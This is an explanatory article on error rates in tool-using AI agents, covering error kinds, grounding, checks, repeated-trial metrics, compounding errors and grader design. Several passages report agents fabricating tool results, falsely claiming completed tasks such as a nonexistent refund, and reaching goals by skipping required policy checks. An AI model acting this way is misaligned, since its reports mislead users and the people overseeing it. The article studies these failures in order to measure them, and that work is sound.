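# Tool use by AI agents: how grounding and repeated checks affect error rates

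## How a tool-using agent works and what counts as an error

An AI agent is a computer program that combines a language model with tools to carry out a task over several steps. The language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine, a database, a calendar or a program that runs code. An agent can use them to look up a current price or cancel an order, which a model alone could only write about. When it finishes, the agent reports what it found or did, and the user often sees only that report.

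Such reports can be wrong, so developers add checks to try to catch the errors. The same model may reread its answer, a different model may grade it, or the surrounding program may query the calendar to see whether the meeting is there. Every check takes time and costs money, and checks are sometimes wrong too. The practical question is whether one more check lowers the share of wrong results that reach the user.

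### One task, step by step

The *Tutorial* for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows the whole process with a small calendar agent. The user asks the agent to look at Monday, March 30, 2026, and schedule a one-hour planning session that avoids conflicts. One of the agent's two tools lists the events on a given date. The other creates an event from a title, start time, end time and, optionally, a list of attendees.

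"The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It only outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with stated arguments. The program around the model, the harness, runs the call and feeds back the tool return, meaning whatever the tool sends back. The task then goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of both tools.
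2. The model outputs a call to the listing tool, with March 30 as the argument.
3. The harness runs the tool. The return contains one existing meeting, from 14:00 to 15:00.
4. The harness adds the return to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which now outputs a call to create a session from 10:00 to 11:00.
5. The harness runs that call as well. The return contains an event number and the status "created".
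6. The model outputs no further call. It writes a final message: there was a meeting from 2pm to 3pm, and the planning session is on the calendar for 10am to 11am.

The harness repeats the middle steps as long as the model's output contains tool calls. The loop can also stop because the model hits a length limit or refuses the request, and Anthropic leaves the developer to handle those cases. A harness that treated every stop as completion would return unfinished tasks as if they were done.

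### Where errors enter

Six kinds of error can occur in this sequence. The agent can choose the wrong tool, give a tool the wrong argument, fabricate tool use, misread what a tool returns or falsely claim to have completed the task. The tool can also return a wrong result.

The model picks a wrong tool if, for example, it creates the session without first listing the day's events. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for agents, groups leaving out a necessary tool and picking an unsuitable one in the same category. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) separates them and also has a category for agents that identify the correct tool but never run it. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) separately counts the opposite mistake of calling a tool for a question that needs none.

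Wrong arguments are harder to notice. In Anthropic's tutorial, a simpler version of the calendar agent is asked to schedule a meeting with Alice and Bob at 10am. The arguments in the printed sample output give a start time without a time zone, so a calendar set to another zone would put the meeting at the wrong hour. They also include no attendees. The printout may be abridged, but if it is complete, the tool would accept the call (attendees are optional), nobody would get an invitation, and the agent would still announce a meeting with Alice and Bob in its final message.

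Some bad arguments do produce an error. In a later version of the tutorial's agent, the calendar refuses any event with more than ten attendees, the harness marks the return as an error, and the model responds by offering to split the meeting in two. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal for the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that connects models to tools, would send all rejected arguments back to the model in this way so that it can correct the call. But a rule of this kind checks only an argument's form, so it would accept either March 23 or March 30, whichever date was correct.

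In fabricated tool use, the agent reports a tool result although no tool ran. For example, its final message might describe Monday's schedule when it never made a listing call. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) deals with a related error, in which the model makes a correct call, the tool returns nothing usable, and the model states a value instead of reporting the failure. Soni adds the case in which the tool works but the model mixes invented details into its answer. Both variants involve a real call, so a harness that only confirmed that a call took place would miss them.

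In a misread return, the tool works correctly but the model misuses the result. For example, the model might read 14:00 as 4pm and book the session over the existing meeting. *MCP-Atlas* includes miscalculation and ignoring a key constraint in this category. A model can also fetch the data and then answer without using it.

The tool can also be at fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes tools that report an error from tools that return a well-formed but wrong value. Suppose the listing tool reads an old copy of the calendar, made before someone moved the 14:00 meeting to 10:00. The result looks normal, and the model reads it correctly and picks an hour that appears free, but the new meeting overlaps with the one that was moved.

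The last kind of error occurs in the agent's final message. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani calls this false success, and contrasts it with honest failure, where the agent admits that it could not do the job. This distinction requires separating what the agent says from what is true in the outside system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the full record of what the agent wrote and called the "transcript", and the state of the outside system afterwards the "outcome". Advani also cites work by Cao and colleagues on "corrupt success", in which the agent reaches the right end state by a forbidden route, such as by skipping a required policy check.

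Many of these errors end in a silent failure, where the agent reports the task as done and nothing signals an error, but the result is wrong. Blame can be hard to assign. For example, a calendar connection might list only events the user created, not invitations from others. The agent can then book over a meeting even though every component works as its maker intended. For this reason, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from agent to tool, including the software that connects them.

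### Grounding and truth

An answer is grounded if a tool return or a supplied source supports each claim in it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a sentence s as supported by a source P if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The support need not be word for word. In their example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 when the album came out" counts as supported, although the reader has to do the subtraction.

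A sentence can pass the test and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging factuality, which would also require judging the quality of the source. In the calendar agent's tutorial, for example, there is no calendar, and the code always returns the same text, which includes the status "created". The agent's statement that it scheduled the session is grounded in that text but false.

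A claim can also be true but ungrounded, as it would be if the model guessed that Monday held a 2pm meeting and it did. To an observer, a lucky guess or a correct memory looks the same as faithful use of a source. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) avoids this problem by supplying deliberately false texts. If a text put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "Rome" would be the grounded answer and "Paris" the factual one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats accuracy with respect to a given document and accuracy about the world as separate abilities.

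### Checks and their four outcomes

A check is any step that accepts or rejects a call, a result or an answer before anyone uses it. The verifier carries out the check and may be the same model, another model, a test, a rule or a query to the real system. One possible check in the calendar task compares the final message with the tool returns, but it would pass the tutorial's imaginary booking. Another check lists Monday's events again after the booking and looks for a session at 10:00. The session's presence is a postcondition, a fact about the outside system that must be true if the action succeeded.

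Whatever the verifier, a check has four possible outcomes.

| | The check accepts | The check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is right** | Right result accepted | Right result rejected (false rejection) |
| **The result is wrong** | Wrong result accepted (false acceptance) | Wrong result rejected |

The more common terms "false positive" and "false negative" are easy to misread. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), the verifier looks for unmet criteria, so a false positive is a right result that the verifier rejects. A reader who takes "positive" to mean "passed" will think it is a wrong result that the verifier accepts.

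The two mistakes also have different consequences. A false acceptance gives the user a wrong result, while a false rejection withholds a correct one and may do further damage if the agent has already acted. For example, a harness that rejects a successful booking and tries again can put the same meeting on the calendar twice.

### Success over repeated attempts

An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next try at the same task, partly because a setting called temperature lets the model pick its next token with some randomness. Developers therefore run each task several times and use three measures. pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. For one task on which each attempt independently succeeds with chance p:

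pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where the agent has to get the same request right every time. The older pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where a developer can test many attempts and keep one that works. However, pass@k reflects what a user can expect only if some check can tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

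If an agent has a 0.9 chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, independent of its other attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 0.99999. The chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so about four in ten sets of five attempts include at least one failure.

The figure of 0.59 depends on the words "every task". Two other agents could have the same average and behave quite differently:

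| Mix of tasks | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds with chance 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
| Half always succeed, half succeed with chance 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.9998 | 0.66 |
| Nine in ten always succeed, one in ten always fails | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the bottom row, the agent solves the easy tasks on all five attempts and fails the hard ones on all five, so retrying never turns a failure into a success. This is an extreme case of correlated errors, which occur on the same items each time and limit how much further checks can help.

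Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, conclude that evaluators should compute pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall average success rate to the power k generally gives a different number. For a given average success rate, assuming that all tasks are equally hard gives the lowest possible pass^k and the highest possible pass@k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows how tasks differ by sorting them into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently and never.

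When trials are few, the estimate of pass^k also depends on how it is calculated. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 trials on one task, raising its success rate to the fifth power gives an estimated pass^5 of 0.9^5, again 0.59. Yao and colleagues instead count the sets of five trials that contain no failure. Of the 252 possible sets, 126 avoid the failed trial, so the estimate is 0.50. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the first method in effect draws the same trial more than once, and that it overstates pass^k on average.

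### Wrong results delivered and tasks completed

A check changes which results the user gets, which makes improvement easy to misjudge. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and gets 80 right. A check then accepts 72 of the 80 right results and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. The user receives 77 results, 5 of them wrong, so the share of wrong results among those delivered drops from 20% to 6.5%. But the user also receives 72 right results instead of 80, and 23 tasks end without an answer.

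*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses two numbers for this purpose: coverage, the share of questions that get an answer (77% in the example), and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong (6.5%). *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) also classifies the refusals. Under its definitions, 15 of the 23 refusals would be correct abstentions and the other 8 would be "lost value", right answers that the user never saw.

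If errors are counted as a share of all tasks, a check can appear to help just by rejecting results. With 20 of the 100 results wrong, a check that rejected 23 at random would let through about 15 wrong ones on average. Wrong results would fall from 20% to 15% of all tasks but would still make up 20% of the results delivered. A check that rejected everything would bring the number of wrong results delivered to zero.

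A fair comparison of two checks therefore uses the same coverage for both. If the harness retries after a rejection, some of the lost tasks may still be completed, and the comparison should also count the extra attempts.

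## Wrong tool calls and how they spread through a task

An agent can sometimes correct a wrong tool call, for example by trying again after an odd result. If it does not, every later step may use bad data. The harm from wrong calls therefore depends on how common they are and how often agents recover from them.

### How often models call tools correctly

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a standard test of individual tool calls. In its simplest tasks, a model receives a request and a list of tools, and a program compares the model's calls with a stored correct answer. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 309 of these tasks to 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. A task counted as correct only if the model made every required call with the right arguments. Success rates ranged from 66.7% for GPT-5-nano to 86.4% for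 Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a margin of error of four or five percentage points for each model.

Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 81.9% right, while the much newer GPT-5.6-Sol got 72.2%. The format of the calls explains part of the gap. Models normally write a call in JSON, a rigid text format for data. When Patel and colleagues had the models write short Python scripts that called the same tools, GPT-5.6-Sol rose to 82.8%, but GPT-4o fell to 55.0% because it wrote line breaks in a way that crashed the scripts. The scoring program can also reject a correct value that is worded unexpectedly, because it compares arguments as text, ignoring only capitals and punctuation. A failure rate of 14% to 33% on this test does not mean that a deployed agent would make harmful mistakes equally often.

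Good scores on single calls also do not guarantee good results in longer exchanges. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score close to the maximum on BFCL's single-call tasks while failing those that take several turns of conversation.

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, tests such conversations. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow company rules while it looks up and changes records. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 115 tasks and 15 tools, 7 of which can change the database. A task succeeds if the database ends in the right state. On Steel.dev's *τ-bench leaderboard*, last updated in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 70.2% and GPT-5.2 scores 69.9% in evaluations by Sierra Research, which maintains the benchmark. Some developers report higher scores for their own models, up to 88.2%, but they used different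 instructions, tool descriptions and numbers of trials.

Scores also vary greatly with the kind of task. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page lists one model at 94.7% on one part of the series, 76.7% on airline tasks, 69.9% on retail tasks and 38.1% on the banking tasks of the newer τ³-bench. The best overall score on LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* page in June 2026 was 72.9%, though the page covered only four models and the models' developers supplied all four scores. Terminal-Bench's developers also report a large drop between versions of their benchmark, which tests agents on command-line work. Claude Fable 5 solved 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 and 33.8% of those in version 3.0, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 78.9% to 21.1%. A high score may therefore mean only that the tasks have become easy for current models.

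Most of these figures come from single attempts. Steel.dev, for example, labels Claude Sonnet 4.5's 62.9% as pass^1 and gives no result for a larger k. An average of 70% could mean a pass^5 anywhere from 17% to 70%, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. A few projects have begun to measure consistency directly. CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, uses pass^3 to rank competition entries. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard has stopped adding new models while its maintainers work on measuring reliability. They also removed one agent's results after finding test tasks among the examples in its instructions.

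### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each step succeeds when all the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole sequence is free of errors is their product:

P(no errors) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every step has the same success rate, the product shrinks quickly as the task gets longer:

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
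|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

To finish a 20-step task without error nine times in ten, an agent would need to get about 99.5% of its steps right.

The formula is exact when each rate is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps were correct. In practice, people often take an average success rate from a test of single calls and raise it to the power n. This shortcut assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Using it to predict success on the whole task also assumes that any single error ruins the task and that the agent never repairs one.

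The independence assumption fails when errors cluster on the same tasks. For example, if an agent gets every step right in 95% of tasks and every step wrong in the other 5%, its average success rate per step is 95%. It also completes 95% of its 20-step tasks, not the 36% in the table.

Fixing mistakes matters just as much. If an agent with a 95% success rate per step fixed half of its mistakes before going on, its effective rate would be 97.5%, and it would finish about 60% of 20-step tasks. But a model may do worse at each step as its conversation gets longer, so a rate measured on short tasks may overestimate success on long ones.

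Patel and colleagues' results show that the shortcut can fail badly. They also tested the 14 models on 52 chains of 2 to 20 calls, in which later calls depended on the results of earlier ones. The models completed between 69.2% and 98.1% of the chains. GPT-5.6-Terra completed 98.1%, although it had solved only 73.5% of the general BFCL tasks. The shortcut, raising 0.735 to the sixth power, would have predicted a completion rate of only 16% for six-call chains. The margins of error, up to 12 points with 52 chains, are far too small to explain the difference. The general tasks were evidently harder for this model, or harder to match exactly, than the individual calls in the chains.

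### Separating new mistakes from inherited ones

A wrong call late in a task may be a new mistake, or it may follow from an earlier one. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, separated the two with artificial chains of up to eight calls. Each tool takes a whole number and returns another, using a formula whose constants the model never sees. The model must choose the next tool according to whether its current number is odd or even. If it chooses wrongly, it gets a wrong number, which may require a different tool at the next step than the correct number would have.

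The researchers ran each model in two ways, which they call arms:

- In the teacher-forced arm, the model received a correct history before every step, whatever it had done earlier. The share of correct calls in this arm is the local correctness p.
- In the free-running arm, the model continued from its own results, including any wrong ones. The share of correct calls in this arm is the global correctness g.

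The loss is L = 1 − g/p, the fraction of the model's ability that disappears when it has to live with its own earlier mistakes. If g equals p, the loss is zero. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, were:

| Calls in the chain | p (correct history) | g (own history) | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
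| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

As chains got longer, the model's accuracy fell modestly when it was given a correct history and sharply when it worked from its own. In six-call chains, it made the right call 57.2% of the time after a correct history and 17.9% of the time after its own, so its earlier mistakes reduced its accuracy by about two thirds. Allam 2 7B, another small model, had almost the same proportional loss at six calls (0.684), but it tended to pick the opposite of what the odd-even rule required, so its results are weak evidence about models that can do the task.

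The three larger models made few or no mistakes. Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 free-running steps, and GPT-OSS 120B made one new error. The tasks were easy for these models, so their near-zero losses don't show how they would cope after a mistake.

In four-call chains, Llama 3.3 70B seemed immune to the spread of errors, but six of its seven errors fell on the last call, where they could not affect later calls. In six-call chains, it lost 0.190 of its ability. That figure comes from only 12 chains and has a wide margin of error (0.062 to 0.345), but it suggests that short tests can miss the problem in larger models too.

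### Why exact matching hides recovery

In the figures above, a call counts as correct only if it matches a stored reference sequence. Suppose the reference sequence continues with 713, but the model called the wrong tool and got 280. Every later call in the reference sequence depends on 713, which the model cannot work out because it does not have the tools' constants. Even if it applies the odd-even rule perfectly from then on, all its remaining calls count as wrong.

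In the experiment, none of the 869 steps that followed a mistake counted as correct. After a mistake, a model could return to the reference sequence only by coincidence, with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 at each step. Noorain and colleagues point out that a model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would have produced the same data as one that never did.

Under this scoring rule, the loss at step t follows directly from the earlier success rates:

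Lₜ = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ₋₁)

Like the compounding formula, this grader assumes that errors are never repaired. A good fit between the formula and these scores is therefore not evidence that agents cannot recover from errors.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored the saved outputs with a different rule, which counts a call as correct if it follows from the number the model has, even if that number is wrong. By that measure, an earlier mistake lowered later accuracy by about 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for Allam 2 7B, compared with 100% under exact matching. Both estimates are uncertain (2% to 27% and 7% to 50%). The new rule also does not measure whether the task succeeded. If an agent looks up the wrong customer and then handles that customer's order correctly, the rule counts only one wrong call, even though the task failed.

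A fixed reference sequence can also penalize an agent that has made no mistake. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent auditing an expense claim, which can get the total on a receipt by looking at the image, running text-recognition software or writing a script. Their benchmark, TAE-Bench, has 191 tasks, each with a list of facts and results that an agent might need to establish and a map of how they support one another. A call earns credit if it is the first to establish one of these facts or results, or if it prepares for such a call, whichever tool the agent used. A separate program checks the final result. The lists can still omit a useful step, so Liu and colleagues recommend checking for useful calls that received no credit and irrelevant calls that did.

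### How the grader changes the measured effect

A poor grader can distort results far more than this. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) rescored 33,583 traces (records of agent runs) from 13 models that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The stored reference answers were only descriptions of the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". An earlier grader matched text and could accept an answer that shared a single longer word with the description, so an agent could invent a temperature for Mumbai and pass by naming the city.

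Gurram replaced this grader with a validator, a program that uses fixed rules and no language model. A run passes only if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent ran every required tool, in the right order where order matters.
2. The arguments that the tools actually received match the user's request.
3. If the task involves changing data, the agent made exactly the right changes.
4. The final answer contains every required value, and each value agrees with what the correct call returns.

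The program can recompute what the agent should have received because most of the simulated tools always return the same result for the same arguments. When Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls, the simulator reproduced every result. The validator works out the required calls from the user's request rather than from the stored call sequences, because those sequences contradicted the request in 360 of the 945 tasks it could check.

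On 306 traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash, text matching gave a success rate of 63.4% and the validator gave 5.6%. In 94% of those traces, no tool ran. The model usually wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Across seven models, the rankings from text matching and the validator were almost unrelated.

Human grading was inconclusive because the annotators saw the same vague descriptions. They usually agreed with one another but differed from the validator on 18 of 85 traces. The recomputed tool returns supported the validator in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none, and the other two were ambiguous.

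Gurram then measured how one wrong argument affects a task. Seven models ran each task twice, giving 1,085 pairs of runs. One run in each pair was normal. In the other, after the model wrote its first tool call, the harness replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The model then received the weather for Manchester and continued the task.

The change raised the error rate measured by the validator from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 points before rounding. A panel of three language models compared each answer with the task description and found an increase of only 2.5 points, from 67.2% to 69.7%. The panel had marked most answers wrong even without the change, so fewer correct answers were left to become wrong. The error rate measured by text matching fell by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city can still share words with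 the description.

If a check caught and repaired every one of these planted errors, the measured improvement would be 22 points using the validator but only 2.5 points using the panel, which is too small to distinguish from chance with this many runs. The agent's text-matching score would fall slightly. A reported benefit from a check therefore means little unless we know how the researchers decided which final results were right.

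Agents also often failed to recover from the planted errors. In 157 of the 286 runs that turned from right to wrong, the failure occurred because the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In the 376 pairs where the altered run had at least one working call and no rejected ones, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. A rule that checked only the form of the arguments would have accepted "Manchester" as a valid argument.

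The error rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026, because most of the models are old, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and the harness did not show them the names of the tools' arguments. When Gurram included those names in a rerun, GPT-4o mini's accuracy in unaltered runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The planted error also had almost no effect on two of the seven models, because they ran so few working tool calls that there was rarely anything to corrupt. The comparison between graders is more reliable, since all of them scored the same runs.

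### When tools change their names

A model that calls a familiar tool correctly may fail when a developer renames it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 requests from public benchmarks and changed the tools supplied with them. For example, they renamed a currency tool from "currency_conversion.get_rate" to "fx_historical_lookup" but kept its description. In other versions they reworded the description, renamed the arguments, made all these changes at once, or added tools with similar names that did something else. The list of tools always included the correct one and never held more than ten.

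The table gives the percentage of requests for which a model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool:

| Model | Original tools | New name | New description | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7 | 50.4 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19.4 | 47.5 | 29.3 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 31.4 | 14.6 | 20.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6 | 25.6 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 10.1 | 17.8 |
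| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9 | 19.6 | 9.1 | 13.6 |

The four recent models at the bottom of the table chose wrongly for 3.9% to 8.6% of requests with the original tools and for 19.6% to 31.4% after the name change. They ran without step-by-step reasoning, which they can produce before answering and which might have reduced these errors.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to habits from training. They removed the tool list, asked six models to make a tool call ten times per request, and recorded how often each model named its favorite tool. None of the six was among the four recent models. On average, the favorite appeared in 61% to 78% of the samples. When the list did contain the favorite, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tool in about 5% or 6% of cases, however strong its preference. When the researchers replaced the favorite with an equivalent tool with a different name, the error rate was 18.3%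 for the fifth of requests with the weakest preferences and 79.0% for the fifth with the strongest.

Five existing methods for reducing wrong tool calls did not solve this problem. Relign, PALADIN and Gorilla retrain the model, while LinSteer and PRISMS adjust its internal activity as it runs. The researchers trained or tuned all five on the original tools. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, again as percentages of requests, were:

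| Method | Original tools | New name | Average over all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 50.4 | 41.4 |
| Relign | 14.6 | 55.2 | 42.4 |
| PALADIN | 15.4 | 54.6 | 42.2 |
| Gorilla | 13.2 | 58.9 | 43.4 |
| LinSteer | 15.1 | 54.2 | 42.1 |
| PRISMS | 15.8 | 53.3 | 41.7 |

The average also counts wrong arguments in the two versions with new argument names. Each method reduced errors on the original tools by 7 to 10 points but increased them by 3 to 9 points after the name change. None lowered the average, although the increase for PRISMS was too small to be statistically reliable. Qwen3.5 9B showed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues call this "hallucination escape", because the errors move to other versions of the tools instead of going away.

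Their explanation is that the methods strengthened the models' existing preferences. When they repeated the test without a tool list, the models named their favorites more consistently after treatment. The methods that strengthened this habit most also raised the average error rate most.

In 120 pairs of related requests that needed different tools, such as converting euros at today's rate and finding the rate on a past date, 37% to 50% of the repairs on one request came with a new error on the other.

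Qi and colleagues also propose a method called EscapeGuard. It estimates from the model's internal activity whether the available tools conflict with a habit, and if so, it strengthens the model's attention to the tool descriptions. With Llama 3.1 8B, wrong selections after the name change fell from 50.4% to 8.6%, and the average over all six versions fell from 41.4% to 17.2%. The method needs access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a model over the internet usually do not have.

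A simple rule in the harness can reject calls to tools that are not on the current list, but it cannot catch a call to the wrong tool on the list. Testing a fix on a single set of tools cannot show whether it removes errors or moves them elsewhere, so developers need to repeat the test after changing the tools' names and descriptions.

### Recovering from a wrong choice

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, studied what agents do after they pick a wrong tool. They planted "canary" tools, which look suitable but have a specific flaw, among 12 working ones. Some canaries, for example, returned old data, and others required a password the agent did not have. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometers, GPT-4.1 called a canary named "advanced_convert_units", described as having "research-grade" accuracy, instead of the ordinary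 conversion tool. Inflated descriptions like this one were by far the most effective trap for the six commercial models in the study.

Eight models attempted 120 tasks. The researchers counted a run as recovered if the agent called a canary and later called a correct tool. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 82% of the runs in which it called a canary, but there were only 11 of these. GPT-5.2 recovered in 55% of 110 such runs, GPT-4.1 in 34% of 155 and Llama 3.1 8B in 18% of 162.

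Across 1,313 runs in which an agent had called a canary, 52% of those with a recovery succeeded, compared with 16% of those without one. A language model from a different developer judged success, and it agreed with a human grader on 38 of 40 runs. Because the tools returned invented data, it judged whether the agent had carried out the task properly, not whether its answer was true.

Anand and Chattaraj suggest adding a lightweight check after each call, such as one that looks for signs of outdated data in the tool's output. The gap between 52% and 16% probably overstates the benefit of such a check, because stronger models recover more often and also complete more tasks for other reasons, and easier tasks may favor both recovery and success. Paired runs like Gurram's, with the same model attempting the same task with and without the check, would give a fairer estimate.

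## Grounding answers in what the tools return

A correct tool call helps only if the agent uses the result in its answer. Without a tool, a language model answers factual questions from the patterns that training left in its parameters. It can usually recall facts that appeared often in the training data. Rare facts may be missing or mixed up with similar ones, and the model can still produce a plausible value. A tool result puts the value in the text the model is reading, so the model only has to copy it.

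Search should therefore help most with obscure or recent facts, and with questions that combine several facts, where failing to recall one makes the answer wrong. Cheng and colleagues relied on this when they built the search part of the FACTS Leaderboard. They could not guarantee that a given fact was missing from every model's training data, so they chose questions about little-known subjects and questions that need several facts in sequence.

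Copying lowers the error rate only if a tool actually ran, the model used the return, and the return was true.

### Factual error with and without search

SimpleQA is a set of factual questions with short answers. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5) answered 55% of them correctly, answered 40% wrongly and left the rest unanswered, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). *HalluHard* (2026) reports that the same model with web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA. That is close to the maximum, because SimpleQA itself has an estimated error rate of about 3%. The two accuracy figures come from separate tests, but differences in procedure are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

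A model can also make fewer errors by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, using results from the GPT-5 card. They got similar shares right (24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini), but o4-mini almost always guessed and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. Declining leaves more questions unanswered, whereas search can both reduce errors and raise the number of right answers.

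OpenAI also tested longer answers. The FActScore prompts ask for biographies of notable people, and the LongFact prompts ask about specific objects or broad concepts. The model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, and a second copy checked them with a web browser. The table combines OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Each cell gives the percentage of claims that were false, first without browsing and then with it.

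| Model | Biographies | Objects | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7 → 1.0 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 1.1 → 0.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 0.9 → 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8 → 2.1 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| o3 | 24.2 → 5.7 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 5.9 → 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 37.7 → 5.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 2.3 → 3.1 |

Browsing cut errors in biographies by roughly three quarters or more. It made much less difference for broad concepts, where o4-mini's error rate rose slightly. *HalluHard* notes that LongFact covers topics that are extensively documented online, so models can often answer from memory. The grader also browses, so if a web page is wrong, a browsing model can copy the mistake and the grader can then mark it correct based on the same page.

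Models still make some errors when they can browse. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, compared with 12.7% and 22.0% for o3. These figures are approximate because the automated grader agreed with human graders on only 75% of claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, but it does not separate the effect of search.

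In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same 418 questions with and without search. On average, six models answered about 53% correctly from memory and 94% with genuine search results.

Search can also help models find mistakes in existing text. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web results helped five Qwen3 models detect, locate and correct false statements. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, but some weaker models with search still did worse than the best models without it.

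A model that searches may still answer correctly from memory. To limit this, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) asks about facts from a 90-day window, which are less likely to be in the training data. It also tests models without tools, four times per question, to measure how much they can answer from memory. The window is imperfect because some facts leak before their official date and models' training data ends at different times.

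### Answers when no tool ran

If no tool ran, there is nothing to copy, but the model may still fabricate a result. Gurram measured how often this happened in the runs with planted wrong arguments. A fixed rule counted a run as fabricated if the agent received no tool output and its final answer still asserted a result or action that could only have come from a tool. The rate ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models, some of which are in the table:

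| Model | Runs with a tool call (%) | Fabricated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 14.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 38.5 |
| Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 42.5 |

These are minimum rates, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model used as a judge flagged. The judge also flagged 96% of the runs that the rule flagged.

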